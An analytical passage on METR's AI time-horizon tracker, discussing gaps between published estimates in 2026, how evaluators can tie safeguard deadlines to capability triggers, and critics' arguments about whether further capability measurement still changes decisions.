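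The gap is longer if a usable estimate has to include an upper limit. The last record-setting model whose estimate had one was Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added on 20 February. From then until November, the public had no new estimate of the best horizon with both a lower and an upper limit. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon grows 5.7-fold in those nine months.

METR warns readers not to treat its tracker as a complete record of the most capable models, and its staff spent part of those months on company assessments and on the expenditure horizon. The gap matters because evaluators outside METR may have no other source for the current horizon.

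In the February example, a developer had to have its safeguards ready by the time the horizon reached 20 hours. The trend reached that level in late April. The May figure of "at least 16 hours" could not confirm this, because it was compatible with both 17 hours and 60. The assumed response time was three months, but an evaluator who waited for a published horizon above 20 hours would have lost almost seven, and would have learned only on 20 November that the best horizon was already about 40 hours.

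On the index, GPT-6 Astra scored four points above GPT-5.6 Sol, which would have set off the 2.5-point trigger in September, up to 11 weeks before METR's update. A schedule that depends on somebody else's measurements should also require the evaluator to assume that the trend has continued, and to test on that basis, if no new horizon is published within one doubling time.

### Whether more measurement still changes decisions

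Some critics think that measuring general capabilities more closely is no longer worth the effort. They argue that people who use AI every day already know roughly what it can do, and that a precise curve mostly benefits investors and AI companies. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to beat each other's time horizons, and that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope that the curve will keep rising. The critics compare the curve to Moore's law, the prediction that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, which chipmakers came to treat as a target. On this view, evaluators should work on questions directly relevant to developing AI safely, such as whether people can monitor what a model is doing.

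The chart can't have caused the faster growth that began in 2024, because METR first published it in March 2025. It may well have encouraged investment since then, which is a serious drawback of publishing it. An evaluator who publishes a new record should expect companies to advertise it.

But measurement evidently still changes minds. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls METR's November report on Anthropic the most influential new evidence behind a sharp rise in alarm, and says some people who had been more sceptical partly changed their views. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi complains that these sceptics should have believed what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own pace. Their doubt is a good argument for outside measurement. A company that says its research is accelerating may be trying to impress investors,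 and an independent evaluator can check the claim.

A report can change people's minds without changing their decisions. Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold for automated research five days after METR's report, and later that month postponed its next large training run, but the timing doesn't prove that the report caused either.

The best reply to the critics is that a measurement changes a decision most reliably when someone has tied the two together beforehand. If a developer has agreed to run a full evaluation after a 2.5-point rise, and not to expand its use of the new model until the evaluation is finished, the score has an effect even if nobody finds it persuasive. The critics have a stronger case against publishing ever more precise rankings. If a developer must have its safeguards ready when the horizon reaches 20 hours, it makes no difference whether the best horizon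 is 40 hours or 50.
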